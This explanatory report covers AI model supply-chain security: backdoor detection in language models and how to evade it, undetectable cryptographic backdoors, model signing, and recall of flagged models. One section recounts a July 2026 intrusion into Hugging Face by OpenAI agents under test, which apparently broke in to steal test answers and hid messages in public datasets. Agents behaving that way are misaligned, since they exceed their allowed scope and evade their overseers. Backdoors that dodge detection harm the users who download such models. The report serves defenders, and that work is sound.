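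The scanner collects memorised text, picks out recurring fragments, and ranks them as possible triggers by how strongly each produces these effects. Microsoft tested the method on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, some clean and some in which its researchers had planted backdoors. Khilar cites a detection rate of 36 out of 41 backdoored models, or 88%, with no false positives.

The method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the trigger made six models write insecure code that varied. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of them. An attacker could also train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, which would remove one of the patterns the scanner relies on. Microsoft recommends using the scanner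 alongside other defences.

Memorisation is another weak point of Microsoft's approach. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the approach on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak signs of memorised examples. In their own method, they take a second model that they assume is clean and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the numbers that the suspect model computes internally. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a larger set of prompts and look for those on which the two differ most.

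One of the test backdoors made the model quote Voldemort whenever a user wrote about Harry Potter with obsessive enthusiasm. The method can help detect this backdoor because prompts near the trigger, such as a calm remark about Hogwarts, also make the two models diverge. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each of eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the simpler version of their score reached 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. But the researchers deliberately included a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. The method produces a list of suspicious prompts for a person to interpret, so it has no detection rate to compare with Microsoft's.

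Khilar's method, published in November 2026, never runs the suspect model. The tester subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect's to get ΔW, the changes made by further training. For each token t in the vocabulary, the tester multiplies ΔW by x_t, the numbers that represent the token at that layer, and measures the size of the result. Some tokens give large results in every retrained model, so the tester compares each one with the mean μ_t and standard deviation s_t from at least five harmless retrained models:

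z_t = (‖ΔW x_t‖ − μ_t) / s_t

The token with the highest z in the early layers is the best guess at part of the trigger. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It found a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, each with about 360 million weights.

Khilar then defeated the method in two ways. The first kept the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and filled those layers with harmless-looking changes, after which the method succeeded in none of 16 cases. The second penalised a high detection score during training, which hid the trigger from the method in both backdoors tested without making them less effective. The method should also miss a ROME edit like PoisonGPT's, because it doesn't examine the matrix that ROME changes. Backdoors may be even harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites a study of another weight-based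 detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing).

Triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028, can also be hard to find. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues told their tools what harmful action a backdoor caused and tried to work back to the trigger. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

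### What cryptography makes undetectable

Some backdoors may be impossible to find in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes two ways to build them. The first works for any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a check to the model so that its output changes when the input carries a valid signature. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which cryptographers believe no practical amount of computing can do.

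The second construction is hard to detect even for a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks that begin with a layer of random numbers. The attacker draws those numbers from a specially designed distribution that contains the backdoor. Distinguishing them from ordinary random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers consider intractable.

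If these assumptions hold, no practical scanner can be guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every kind of model. Some backdoors can still be detected, as Microsoft's 36 detections show. The proof for testers with full access doesn't cover large language models, although Khilar cites later work that extends such proofs to some image-recognition networks.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that the limit does not apply to backdoors installed only through the labels of poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker marks thousands of inputs as "trigger" or "not trigger" and trains a model to tell them apart. A defender with as many marked inputs could run the same training program and get a detector about as accurate as the attacker's model. If the rule separating the two groups is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the attacker's model can't learn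 it from examples either. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument. With a learnable secret rule, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, and with a cryptographically hard rule both stayed at chance.

This offers limited reassurance to someone who downloads a model from a stranger, because the defender in the proof has many known triggers and a person checking a new download usually has none. Instead of relying on poisoned examples, the publisher can also write to the weights directly, as Mithril did. Kaneko mentions a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that plants a cryptographic backdoor this way.

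### No known victims so far

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a backdoor in a model's weights harming anyone outside an experiment. Researchers planted all the backdoors used in the detection tests described above. The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that public models are clean, because a person who receives a planted false answer will probably take it for an ordinary mistake. Attackers may also have had little reason to train backdoors into models, since the people behind the fake Qwen2 models and the GGUF trojan got their code onto hubs without training anything.

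## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In the earlier cases, attackers opened accounts on model hubs and uploaded files, as ordinary members do. In July 2026, intruders got inside Hugging Face's own production systems. A compromised hub could distribute an altered version of a model even if the publisher was honest and users had chosen the right repository.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a detailed technical timeline on 27 July. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, and they apparently broke in to steal the answers to the test.

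### From a dataset to the internal clusters

Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, and the company's servers then process it automatically. The intruders' dataset exploited two weaknesses in that process. The timeline's summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), is more exact about them than the disclosure, which describes both as ways to run code. The first let a dataset make the server read files from its own disk and return their contents, which included passwords and access tokens. The second let the intruders run code through a Jinja2 template in the dataset's configuration. Chat templates can carry the same kind of attack if the program that loads them has no sandbox.

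The code ran in a container, but the intruders took control of the machine running it and collected credentials for other systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, one stolen credential had misconfigured permissions that gave them administrator access to several internal clusters (groups of machines). They also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, which let them make valid tokens of their own. A compromised GitHub app gave them permission to change source code.

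According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the intruders were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for about two and a half days, until the company cut off access on 13 July. Access controls blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, but the intruders still read one secret containing 136 keys. The only customer content they are known to have opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

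Hugging Face closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to the police. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

### What write access would allow

Hugging Face confirmed that the intrusion included write access to some of its source code, which is different from being able to change the models it stores. Either kind of access could do great harm.

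An intruder who could change stored models could publish a new version of a popular one under its real publisher's name. Programs that request the model by name alone would load the new version the next time they fetched an update. The model's page would still show the usual account name, likes and download count, so users would not see the signs that expose an imitation. The intruder might also be able to change the scan results on the page to "ok".

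A model with a million downloads a month would reach many people before anyone intervened. Over two and a half days, with downloads spread evenly:

1,000,000 ÷ 30 × 2.5 ≈ 83,000 downloads

Write access to source code could be worse, because Hugging Face also writes the libraries that load models. If an intruder published an altered release of one, the altered code would run on users' computers whichever model they loaded. Choosing safetensors or leaving trust_remote_code off would not help, because the library itself enforces those choices. The Diffusers flaws had already exposed users in this way by accident.

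An intruder with write access still has to get a change through the company's review and release process. noze reports that in July the intruders opened a pull request (a proposed code change) to probe the system that automatically tests and builds Hugging Face's software.

### Checks that do not depend on the hub

An intruder who controls a hub can replace both a file and its published hash, so users need to check the file against something the intruder can't alter, such as a hash they recorded before the intrusion, a signature the publisher made outside the hub, or an independent copy of the model.

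| What the intruder does | Hash recorded earlier | Signature made outside the hub | Independent earlier copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a file in an existing version | Reveals the change | Reveals the change | Reveals the change |
| Publishes a new version under the old name | Shows a difference, but so would an honest update | Reveals that the publisher did not sign it | Shows a difference, but so would an honest update |
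| Alters a new model before anyone has downloaded it | No help | Reveals the change | No help |

Recording a hash takes little effort. A computer that can read and hash 500 megabytes a second needs less than two minutes for a 54-gigabyte model. The user has to keep the hash somewhere other than the hub and compute it again after each download.

Pinning a commit also keeps out new versions, so it protects against an attacker who can only publish new commits. An intruder who controls the servers could still send the wrong bytes for the pinned commit, although reddotrocket's *Silent Injection* describes pinned code as immune to manipulation upstream. For important models, it is worth checking the hash of the weights as well as pinning the commit.

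Of the three checks, only signatures work for a brand-new model, and the signing key must be out of the intruder's reach. The July intruders could forge identity tokens because the key used to sign them was on a system they had already entered. A publisher who kept a model-signing key on the hub would run the same risk.

Other copies of a model help only if they are independent of the hub. A mirror that updates automatically will soon copy the altered file too, and quantized copies can't be used for a byte-by-byte comparison. A company that saved the original files when it first approved the model has a better copy to compare with, and can keep using it while the hub investigates.

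### The evidence that nobody changed the models

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It made a stronger claim about its container images and published packages, which it said were "verified clean". It could check these directly by comparing their digests (hashes) with the expected ones, and they matched, according to noze. That comparison is convincing as long as the intruders could not also alter the list of expected digests.

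The company also reviewed its source code. According to noze, it found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives a narrower finding, that no unauthorised change shipped to users. The narrower version is easier to reconcile with the pull request, which would normally need a branch and a commit.

One internal database had an audit log, a record of who read or changed what. According to *Every credential was a read*, by the security vendor Delinea, Hugging Face reviewed this log for the whole period and found that the affected machines had written nothing to the database. Network records also showed no sign that the intruders had copied it in bulk.

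While stopping the attack, Hugging Face staff also recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. This unusual source is valuable because it contains the commands the agents sent, including ones that Hugging Face's systems may not have recorded. By matching the logs with the company's records, staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The reconstruction covers only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, and the agents had encrypted much of their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as investigators found after working out the encryption.

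By the time the timeline was published, Hugging Face said more firmly that the intrusion had not affected any other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages. The evidence makes this likely, since the agents were looking for test answers and had no obvious reason to alter a model. But none of these checks compared the stored models with copies from before the intrusion.

Outsiders who had recorded the hashes of individual public models before 9 July could download those models again and check whether the hashes still matched. They could check Hugging Face's published packages the same way. Researchers could also study what the agents had left in public, as the security vendor HiddenLayer did in *Dead Drops in Public* (2026). The agents had hidden compressed data in public datasets on the hub to pass messages and stolen information.

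The audit logs and network records are private, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' accounts of them. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists but did not name them in its disclosure. OpenAI (2026) said that the security company CrowdStrike was helping it confirm what the agents had done in both companies' networks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, so the most detailed account comes from the victim with help from the company whose agents attacked it. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI, later spent six days at OpenAI, but they investigated the agents' behaviour, not the state of Hugging Face's files.

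### Exposed container registries

The intruders at Hugging Face had to exploit several weaknesses and use stolen credentials to get write access. By contrast, anyone could write to about 70% of the more than 8,000 exposed container registries that Trend Micro found in 2023.

An attacker who replaces an image in one of these registries does not need to touch the company's servers, because the servers will fetch it themselves:

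1. A developer packs a model and its software into an image and uploads it with a label, or tag, such as `xray-reader:stable`. The registry records which image the tag refers to.
2. The attacker uploads an altered image with the same tag, and the registry now connects the tag to the attacker's image. Containers that are already running do not change.
3. The company's cluster later starts another container, perhaps because one has crashed or more people are using the service. If the machine has no saved copy of the image, it requests the tag and receives the altered image.
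4. The new container starts with whatever passwords and network access the company gives that service.

Suppose a service runs 20 containers overnight and adds ten on new machines in the morning. If the attacker replaced the image during the night, the ten new containers run the altered version and, if traffic is spread evenly, handle a third of the requests. Staff who investigate a strange answer may examine one of the 20 older containers and find nothing wrong.

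The attacker could replace the model inside the image without changing the software. The service would then start normally and pass a scan for malicious code, but its answers would come from the attacker's model. Trend Micro counted exposed registries, not attacks, and many of those registries may have held test software that no customer used.

Companies can prevent the replacement by requiring a password to write to the registry. They can also deploy an image by its digest instead of its tag, which works like pinning a model to a commit. If the attacker uploads a different image, the cluster will still request the original.

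An exposed registry usually serves one company, so a breach at Hugging Face could reach far more people. But Hugging Face had staff who noticed the intrusion and records that let them investigate it. A company that doesn't know its registry is public is less likely to notice that someone has changed an image.

### One large hub or several smaller ones

Splitting a hub's users among several smaller hubs would limit how many people a single breach could reach. It would not necessarily reduce the average harm. Suppose N users depend on one hub, and the chance of a serious breach in a given year is p. The expected number of affected users is p × N. If the same users divide evenly among k hubs with the same chance of a breach, the expected number is:

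k × p × (N ÷ k) = p × N

As an illustration, suppose a single hub serves all users and has a 2% chance of a breach in a year. If the users were instead split evenly among ten hubs, each with an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one breach would rise to 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Each breach would affect only a tenth of the users, though, and a breach of all ten hubs would be very unlikely. The breaches would not be independent if the hubs ran the same software or copied one another's files.

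The comparison therefore depends partly on whether a large hub is less likely to be breached than a small one. Hugging Face has more resources than most small hubs. Its staff used an AI model running on the company's own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company says took hours instead of days. More than 130 people signed the technical timeline. A large hub can also pay for scanning.

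According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the July intrusion, but the company's systems did not connect the alerts or raise their priority while the attack was under way. The intruders moved between clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

A large hub also attracts attackers because one successful attack can reach so many people, so it may need much better security than a small hub to be as likely to avoid a breach. A sensible compromise is to use a large hub to find models and receive warnings, but to keep approved copies elsewhere. Users then benefit from the hub's well-funded security team without depending on its servers at all times.

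### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face also raised the question of who should control the hub. Nvidia's chief executive confirmed the deal on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). He wrote that more than 200,000 companies use the platform and that developers will not need Nvidia's chips to build on it.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI". In 2025 he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, according to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Delangue approached him about the sale.

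The main security argument for the change of owner is that Nvidia can provide money and engineering. Huang says Nvidia can improve the hub's reliability and safety, and a company of its size could certainly pay for more monitoring and outside audits. However, Nvidia's announcement contains no specific security commitments, and the change does not reduce the number of people who depend on the hub.

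The purchase would also make Nvidia the hub's owner and, by its own account, its largest contributor of open models and data. Nvidia has published more than 500 models there. If it signed those models with keys kept on systems connected to the hub's, one breach could compromise both the files and the signatures meant to protect them. Nvidia can avoid this by keeping its signing systems separate from the hub's.

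Reuters reported on 28 October that the US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Reuters attributed this to two unnamed people (*Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, carried by NDTV). The questions are part of a longer investigation into Nvidia's conduct and may lead to no action. The purchase was still incomplete at the end of October.

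## Model signing

Checking a signature that the publisher made outside the hub still works when an intruder controls the hub. MITRE's ATLAS lists this defence as Code Signing (AML.M0013) and advises organisations to check digital signatures so that untrusted code does not run.

The main tool for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security vendor HiddenLayer led the work and released version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The tool works with models of any format and size.

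### From a folder of files to one signature

A digital signature needs two keys. The publisher computes the signature from a piece of data with a private key, which stays secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that data. For a model, the procedure has five steps:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
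3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. The publisher uploads the signature as a separate file beside the model. This file also holds the manifest and the information needed to check the signature. The model's own files stay as they were.
5. The user's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the list.

For example, suppose a model has three files that contain one letter each. The hash function is SHA-256, which produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The table shows the first eight characters of each hash. After the publisher signs the model, an attacker changes the letter in the chat template from "b" to "d".

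| File | Signed content | Hash in the manifest | Downloaded content | Hash the user computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | a | ca978112 | a | ca978112 |
| Chat template | b | 3e23e816 | d | 18ac3e73 |
| Weights | c | 2e7d2c03 | c | 2e7d2c03 |

The signature on the manifest is still valid, but the program rejects the model because the chat template doesn't match the manifest. If the attacker also edited the manifest to list 18ac3e73, all three files would match it, but the signature would be invalid because the publisher computed it from the old manifest.

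The attacker's remaining option is to sign the new manifest with a different key. The signature would then match the files, but it would come from the wrong signer. The user therefore has to tell the program whose signature to expect, because checking only that the signature is valid would not reveal the substitution.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why the publisher signs one list of the model's files instead of signing each file separately. If every file had its own signature, someone could combine files from different versions, such as new weights with an old configuration, and all the signatures would still be valid. Signing only the weights is worse, since the template and configuration could then be changed without invalidating the signature. The attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* fails if the publisher signs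 the whole bundle and the user checks it before running the model.

An extra file can be as dangerous as an altered one, because a library may run a stray Python file. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to make sure nobody has added, removed or modified any files before they run the signature check.

### Three ways to provide the key

The simplest way to sign a model is with a key pair that the publisher makes and keeps. Users then need a reliable way to get the public key, because an attacker who can replace it can sign anything in the publisher's name. The software developer Simon Josefsson complained in a January 2026 post to a security mailing list that newer signing systems have given up on this problem, which the older system PGP at least tries to address.

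A publisher can instead use a certificate, a document in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a named organisation. Nvidia uses certificates for its own models, and its *Model Signature Verification* has users download the certificate from the same service that supplies the model and the signature. An intruder with full control of that service might be able to replace all three, but a user who had saved the original certificate would notice the change.

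Long-lived private keys can also leak. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids this by giving the publisher a key that lasts for only one signing session. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the exchange:

1. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives an identity token, a short message that confirms who logged in.
2. The publisher's computer makes a temporary key pair.
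3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the temporary public key to that login identity. The certificate typically expires after ten minutes.
4. The publisher signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
5. Rekor adds an entry and returns proof of it. The publisher no longer needs the private key.

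Users can still check the signature years later, because the log entry shows when the publisher signed. They need to know the publisher's login identity, but don't have to obtain a public key in advance. For Granite, this identity is an IBM email address confirmed by IBM's login service. Users need to know these exact details, not just that the model should come from IBM, because an attacker could register a similar-looking address elsewhere.

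### What the public log adds and reveals

Rekor is append-only, which means that its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. It achieves this with a Merkle tree. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. For four entries with hashes e₁ to e₄:

root = H(H(e₁, e₂), H(e₃, e₄))

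To prove that the third entry is in the log, Rekor supplies e₄ and H(e₁, e₂). The user combines these with e₃ and checks that the result equals the root. Each extra hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so about 30 hashes are enough for a log of a billion entries.

Meiklejohn and colleagues compare this with the public logs of website certificates, which followed a 2011 attack on the certificate authority DigiNotar. Such a log makes misuse of an identity visible but doesn't prevent it. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the signature appears in the log, where the company can find it. The log also helps users confirm that they have received the same version as everyone else and not one made for them alone. Both benefits depend on someone reading the log, and a publisher who never checks it for unexpected entries may not learn of a false signature before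 its victims do.

The log permanently publishes a hash, the time of signing, and the signer's identity, which may be an employee's email address, but not the weights. A laboratory that signs an unreleased model may still reveal that it has finished a model. The OpenSSF format also works with a private Sigstore service, which avoids this disclosure but gives outsiders no public log to inspect.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it. A signed model therefore carries the same signature on every site. This is convenient for users of mirrors, but an investigator can't use the signature to determine which site delivered a particular copy.

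### Signing an account of how the model was made

A signature can cover statements about a model as well as its files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that includes Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, divides such statements into three kinds:

- **Integrity:** this model has this hash.
- **Provenance:** a certain process made this model from certain inputs.
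- **Property:** this model has some other quality, such as a particular score on a test.

A signature shows who made a statement about a model, but does not show that the statement is true. A publisher can sign a false account of the training data as easily as a true one. The signature makes the account hard to alter or disown, so users who catch a lie know whom to stop trusting. An unsigned bill of materials, which lists a model's components, cannot be tied to its publisher in this way.

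CoSAI also recommends signing the model as soon as training ends and again at publication. If the company signed only at publication, an insider could alter the model after training and the company would sign the altered version.

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) of Intel Labs propose Atlas, a framework (unrelated to MITRE's catalogue) that aims to make provenance depend less on trusting the publisher. It runs each stage of a model's production inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor, and has the hardware sign a record of the inputs, the software that ran and the outputs.

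Each record also contains the hash of the record before it. Suppose a company fine-tunes model B into F, and a second company quantizes F into Q:

record of F = signed (hash of B, hash of the training data, software, hash of F, hash of B's record)

record of Q = signed (hash of F, software, hash of Q, hash of F's record)

If the first company later rewrites its record of F, that record's hash will no longer match the one in Q's record. A person checking Q first confirms who signed Q's record and checks that the file has the expected hash. They then check the hardware's evidence and follow the chain back as far as their policy requires.

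The researchers tested Atlas while fine-tuning two fairly small models, BERT and a model that ranks search results. Atlas lengthened training by less than 8%, but they call these tests preliminary. They also note that support for this kind of hardware evidence is still limited on graphics chips, where almost all training of large models takes place. The 8% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much Atlas would slow the training of a large language model. Intel also sells the protected processors that the prototype uses.

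A perfect chain of records would show which data a company used to train a model. It would not reveal that the data was poisoned, but if the poisoning was discovered later, investigators could use the records to find every model trained on that data. Many companies want to keep their data secret, so Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a company publish a short cryptographic commitment to its dataset. The company could later prove whether a particular item was included without revealing the rest. Proving that the training ran correctly is much harder, and in 2025 they knew of no method that worked for large models at a reasonable cost.

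### Copies that no longer match

Fine-tuning and quantization change the weights, so the original signature no longer matches and whoever made the new version has to sign it. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a program loads alongside the original model, whose signature stays valid. But *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a service may combine models, adapters and prompt templates while it runs. Signatures on the separate parts don't show that anyone approved the combination.

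A volunteer's signature on a quantized copy of a model shows who made the copy, but not whether they converted the signed original faithfully. A dishonest volunteer could add a backdoor and sign the result. The only direct check is to repeat the conversion and compare the files.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined how often this is possible for the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of these, 198 contained a suitable file. The full-precision weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the 198. None of the 198 recorded the software environment that produced the file, so none met the paper's conditions for an exact repeat.

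The environment matters because compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, handle arithmetic differently. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two answers for 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds after the multiplication, 1.0201 becomes 1.02 and the answer is 0. If it performs both operations before rounding, the answer is 0.0001. Quantization programs use such calculations to choose the scale for each block of weights, so a tiny difference can change the stored numbers.

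Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher had disclosed an unusual amount of information. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one. When they also matched the precision of each tensor and one compiler setting, which the publisher had left out, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on an Intel-type processor and five on an Arm processor. Turning off the arithmetic shortcut made the two types of processor give matching results in most cases, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they tested.

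Some quantization programs first calibrate by running the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most. When the researchers repeated this calibration with the same text, none of the 186 sets of results matched the published ones exactly, and quantizing the model with their own results changed 141 of its 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to supply their calibration results. Liu and Tsai propose that the person who quantizes a model sign a manifest of everything used to make the quantized version, including the original weights, the settings, the calibration results and the environment.

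None of the 198 files met the conditions, partly because the conditions are strict. The GGUF format has no field for the environment, so no file could have met them through its metadata alone. A determined checker can also guess the settings, and in the researchers' tests this worked for at least three of the files.

Repeating the conversion doesn't help if the original is malicious. The quantization attack by Egashira and colleagues relies on the volunteer converting the model correctly, so the publisher's and volunteer's signatures would both be valid, and repeating the conversion would produce the same file.

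### The time it takes

Nearly all the work of signing goes into hashing. To speed this up, the OpenSSF tool can split a large file into chunks C₁ to C_n, by default of one gigabyte, hash them in parallel, and then hash the list of results:

H(H(C₁), H(C₂), …, H(C_n))

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed this on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. The sizes include every file in the repository.

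| Model | Size | Hashing | Hashing and signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 14 GB | 0.9 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1.1 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Gemma 7B | 48 GB | 1.7 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 167 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 seconds | 1,941 seconds |

The 70B repository is five to six times the size of Gemma 7B's but took almost 100 times as long. The smaller models fitted in the server's memory, while the server had to read the larger ones from disk. The times of one or two seconds are therefore unrealistic for most users, who may have to wait a minute or more.

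Checking the signature itself takes only about six milliseconds, but the user also has to hash the files again. CoSAI recommends checking the files right after the download and again just before loading, in case someone has changed them on disk. For the largest models, the second check could delay each server start by many minutes. Because the manifest lists every file separately, the server can skip files it won't load. One copy of the 405B model takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so checking just that copy at the measured speed would take about 12 minutes instead of 32.

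### Who signs and who checks

According to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its catalogue, since March 2025. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge beside these models. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental.

Google's Kaggle has tried automatic signing, in which the publisher uploads a model as usual and the hub signs it under the publisher's Kaggle identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this as both an integration and an experiment. HiddenLayer, which helped build the standard, describes it as a prototype.

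Automatic signing would reach far more publishers than a separate tool, but it gives weaker protection because the hub itself confirms the publisher's identity. An attacker with a stolen upload password could publish a malicious model, and the hub would sign it in the victim's name. Such credentials do leak. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens in 2023. Intruders inside the hub, like those at Hugging Face in July 2026, might be able to forge identities for every publisher, though the public log would still show the false signatures. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" removes the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor holds only if the publisher's signing identity is independent of the distributor.

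Hugging Face offers an older method in which publishers sign each commit with a PGP key they manage themselves. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that fewer than 2% of models used it. Few publishers used the optional PGP signatures on PyPI, Python's package site, either, and PyPI eventually dropped them, partly because users could not verify many of the existing ones. Maven Central, the main site for Java packages, requires signatures, which suggests that publishers will sign if they have to.

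Users probably verify only a tiny share of model downloads, though nobody appears to have published a figure. Nvidia and IBM tell users to install a separate program and run a command to check signatures, which would be unnecessary if the common loading libraries checked them by default. Nvidia's NIM software, which packages models for servers, automatically compares checksums but leaves the signature check to the user. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposed building signing into PyTorch and TensorFlow so that saving a model would also sign it. More than a year later, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) still described enforcement during downloads as manual.

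Companies that run models on Kubernetes can use an add-on from the Sigstore project, which Red Hat also distributes. It inserts a program that checks the model before the model server starts. If the check fails, the server doesn't start. The add-on covers only services that an administrator has labelled for checking.

### Signed malware

A signature shows who published a file but doesn't show whether the file is safe. Anyone with an email account can use Sigstore, so an attacker can sign malware as easily as a company can sign a genuine model. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed every file in their repository. A "Signed" badge might have made the repository more convincing, because few people would have checked the name behind the signature.

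CoSAI replies that a reliable identity lets users set rules. For example, a hospital could set its servers to accept only models signed by IBM or Nvidia. The servers would have refused the fake Privacy Filter and the fake Qwen2 models, however popular they looked. The rule would keep working even if IBM moved its models to another hub or a stranger took over an old account name, because it depends on the signer, not the repository's address. It would not stop IBM from publishing a harmful model by mistake.

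A signer's identity is less useful for blocking known attackers. Once a hub learns that a signer has published malware, it can look for everything else with the same signature, including copies under other account names. This would catch only careless attackers, because an attacker can register a new email address for each model, much as the Qwen2 attacker spread repositories over several accounts.

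Publishers also need a way to withdraw a signature if someone steals their key or they discover a backdoor in their own model. A certificate authority can revoke a long-lived certificate, and users who check for revocations will then reject it. A Sigstore certificate has normally expired before anyone discovers a problem, so there is nothing left to revoke. Instead, the publisher has to announce which signatures are bad, and users have to add the corresponding hashes to a blocklist or stop accepting the publisher's identity from a certain date. In either case, a computer that has already loaded the model will keep using it unless it checks again.

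## Bills of materials and the March 2026 government guidance

When a hub withdraws a malicious or vulnerable model, people who downloaded it keep their copies, and other sites may still offer it. Fine-tuned and quantized versions also stay in use. To warn everyone affected, someone has to find out who has the model or something made from it.

Nguyen and colleagues traced where their 16,977 flagged models had ended up. The study measures how far a recall of these models would have to reach. It does not measure how well any recall has worked, because hubs had not necessarily withdrawn the models.

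### Where flagged models turn up

The list of models came from Insights DB, Protect AI's database of scan results, as of January 2026. The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name and downloaded every file that contained it. They also searched the code of Hugging Face Spaces. To find descendants, they used the `base_model` label, where publishers can name the model they started from.

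| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models they found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 code repositories |
| Code repositories that also publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Base models of other models on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants, 43 of them also flagged |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

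Some of these mentions are harmless. The most frequently mentioned model, at 976 times, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. YOLO11 has the most descendants, with 100, and scanners often flag YOLO files by mistake. A package counted if its code repository mentioned a flagged model, so the package itself may not contain the model.

In other ways the counts are too low. The search missed private code, programs that assemble a model's name while running, and descendants whose publishers left the `base_model` label blank.

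Malicious code in a model's pickle file would not usually carry over to its descendants, because saving a fine-tuned model normally writes a new file. But the person who did the fine-tuning had to load the original and may have run the code. The sentiment classifier found in 449 code repositories has 24 descendants, which account for more than half of all downloads of the 419. Only four of these descendants have moved to safetensors, and the hub had not scanned most of the 24.

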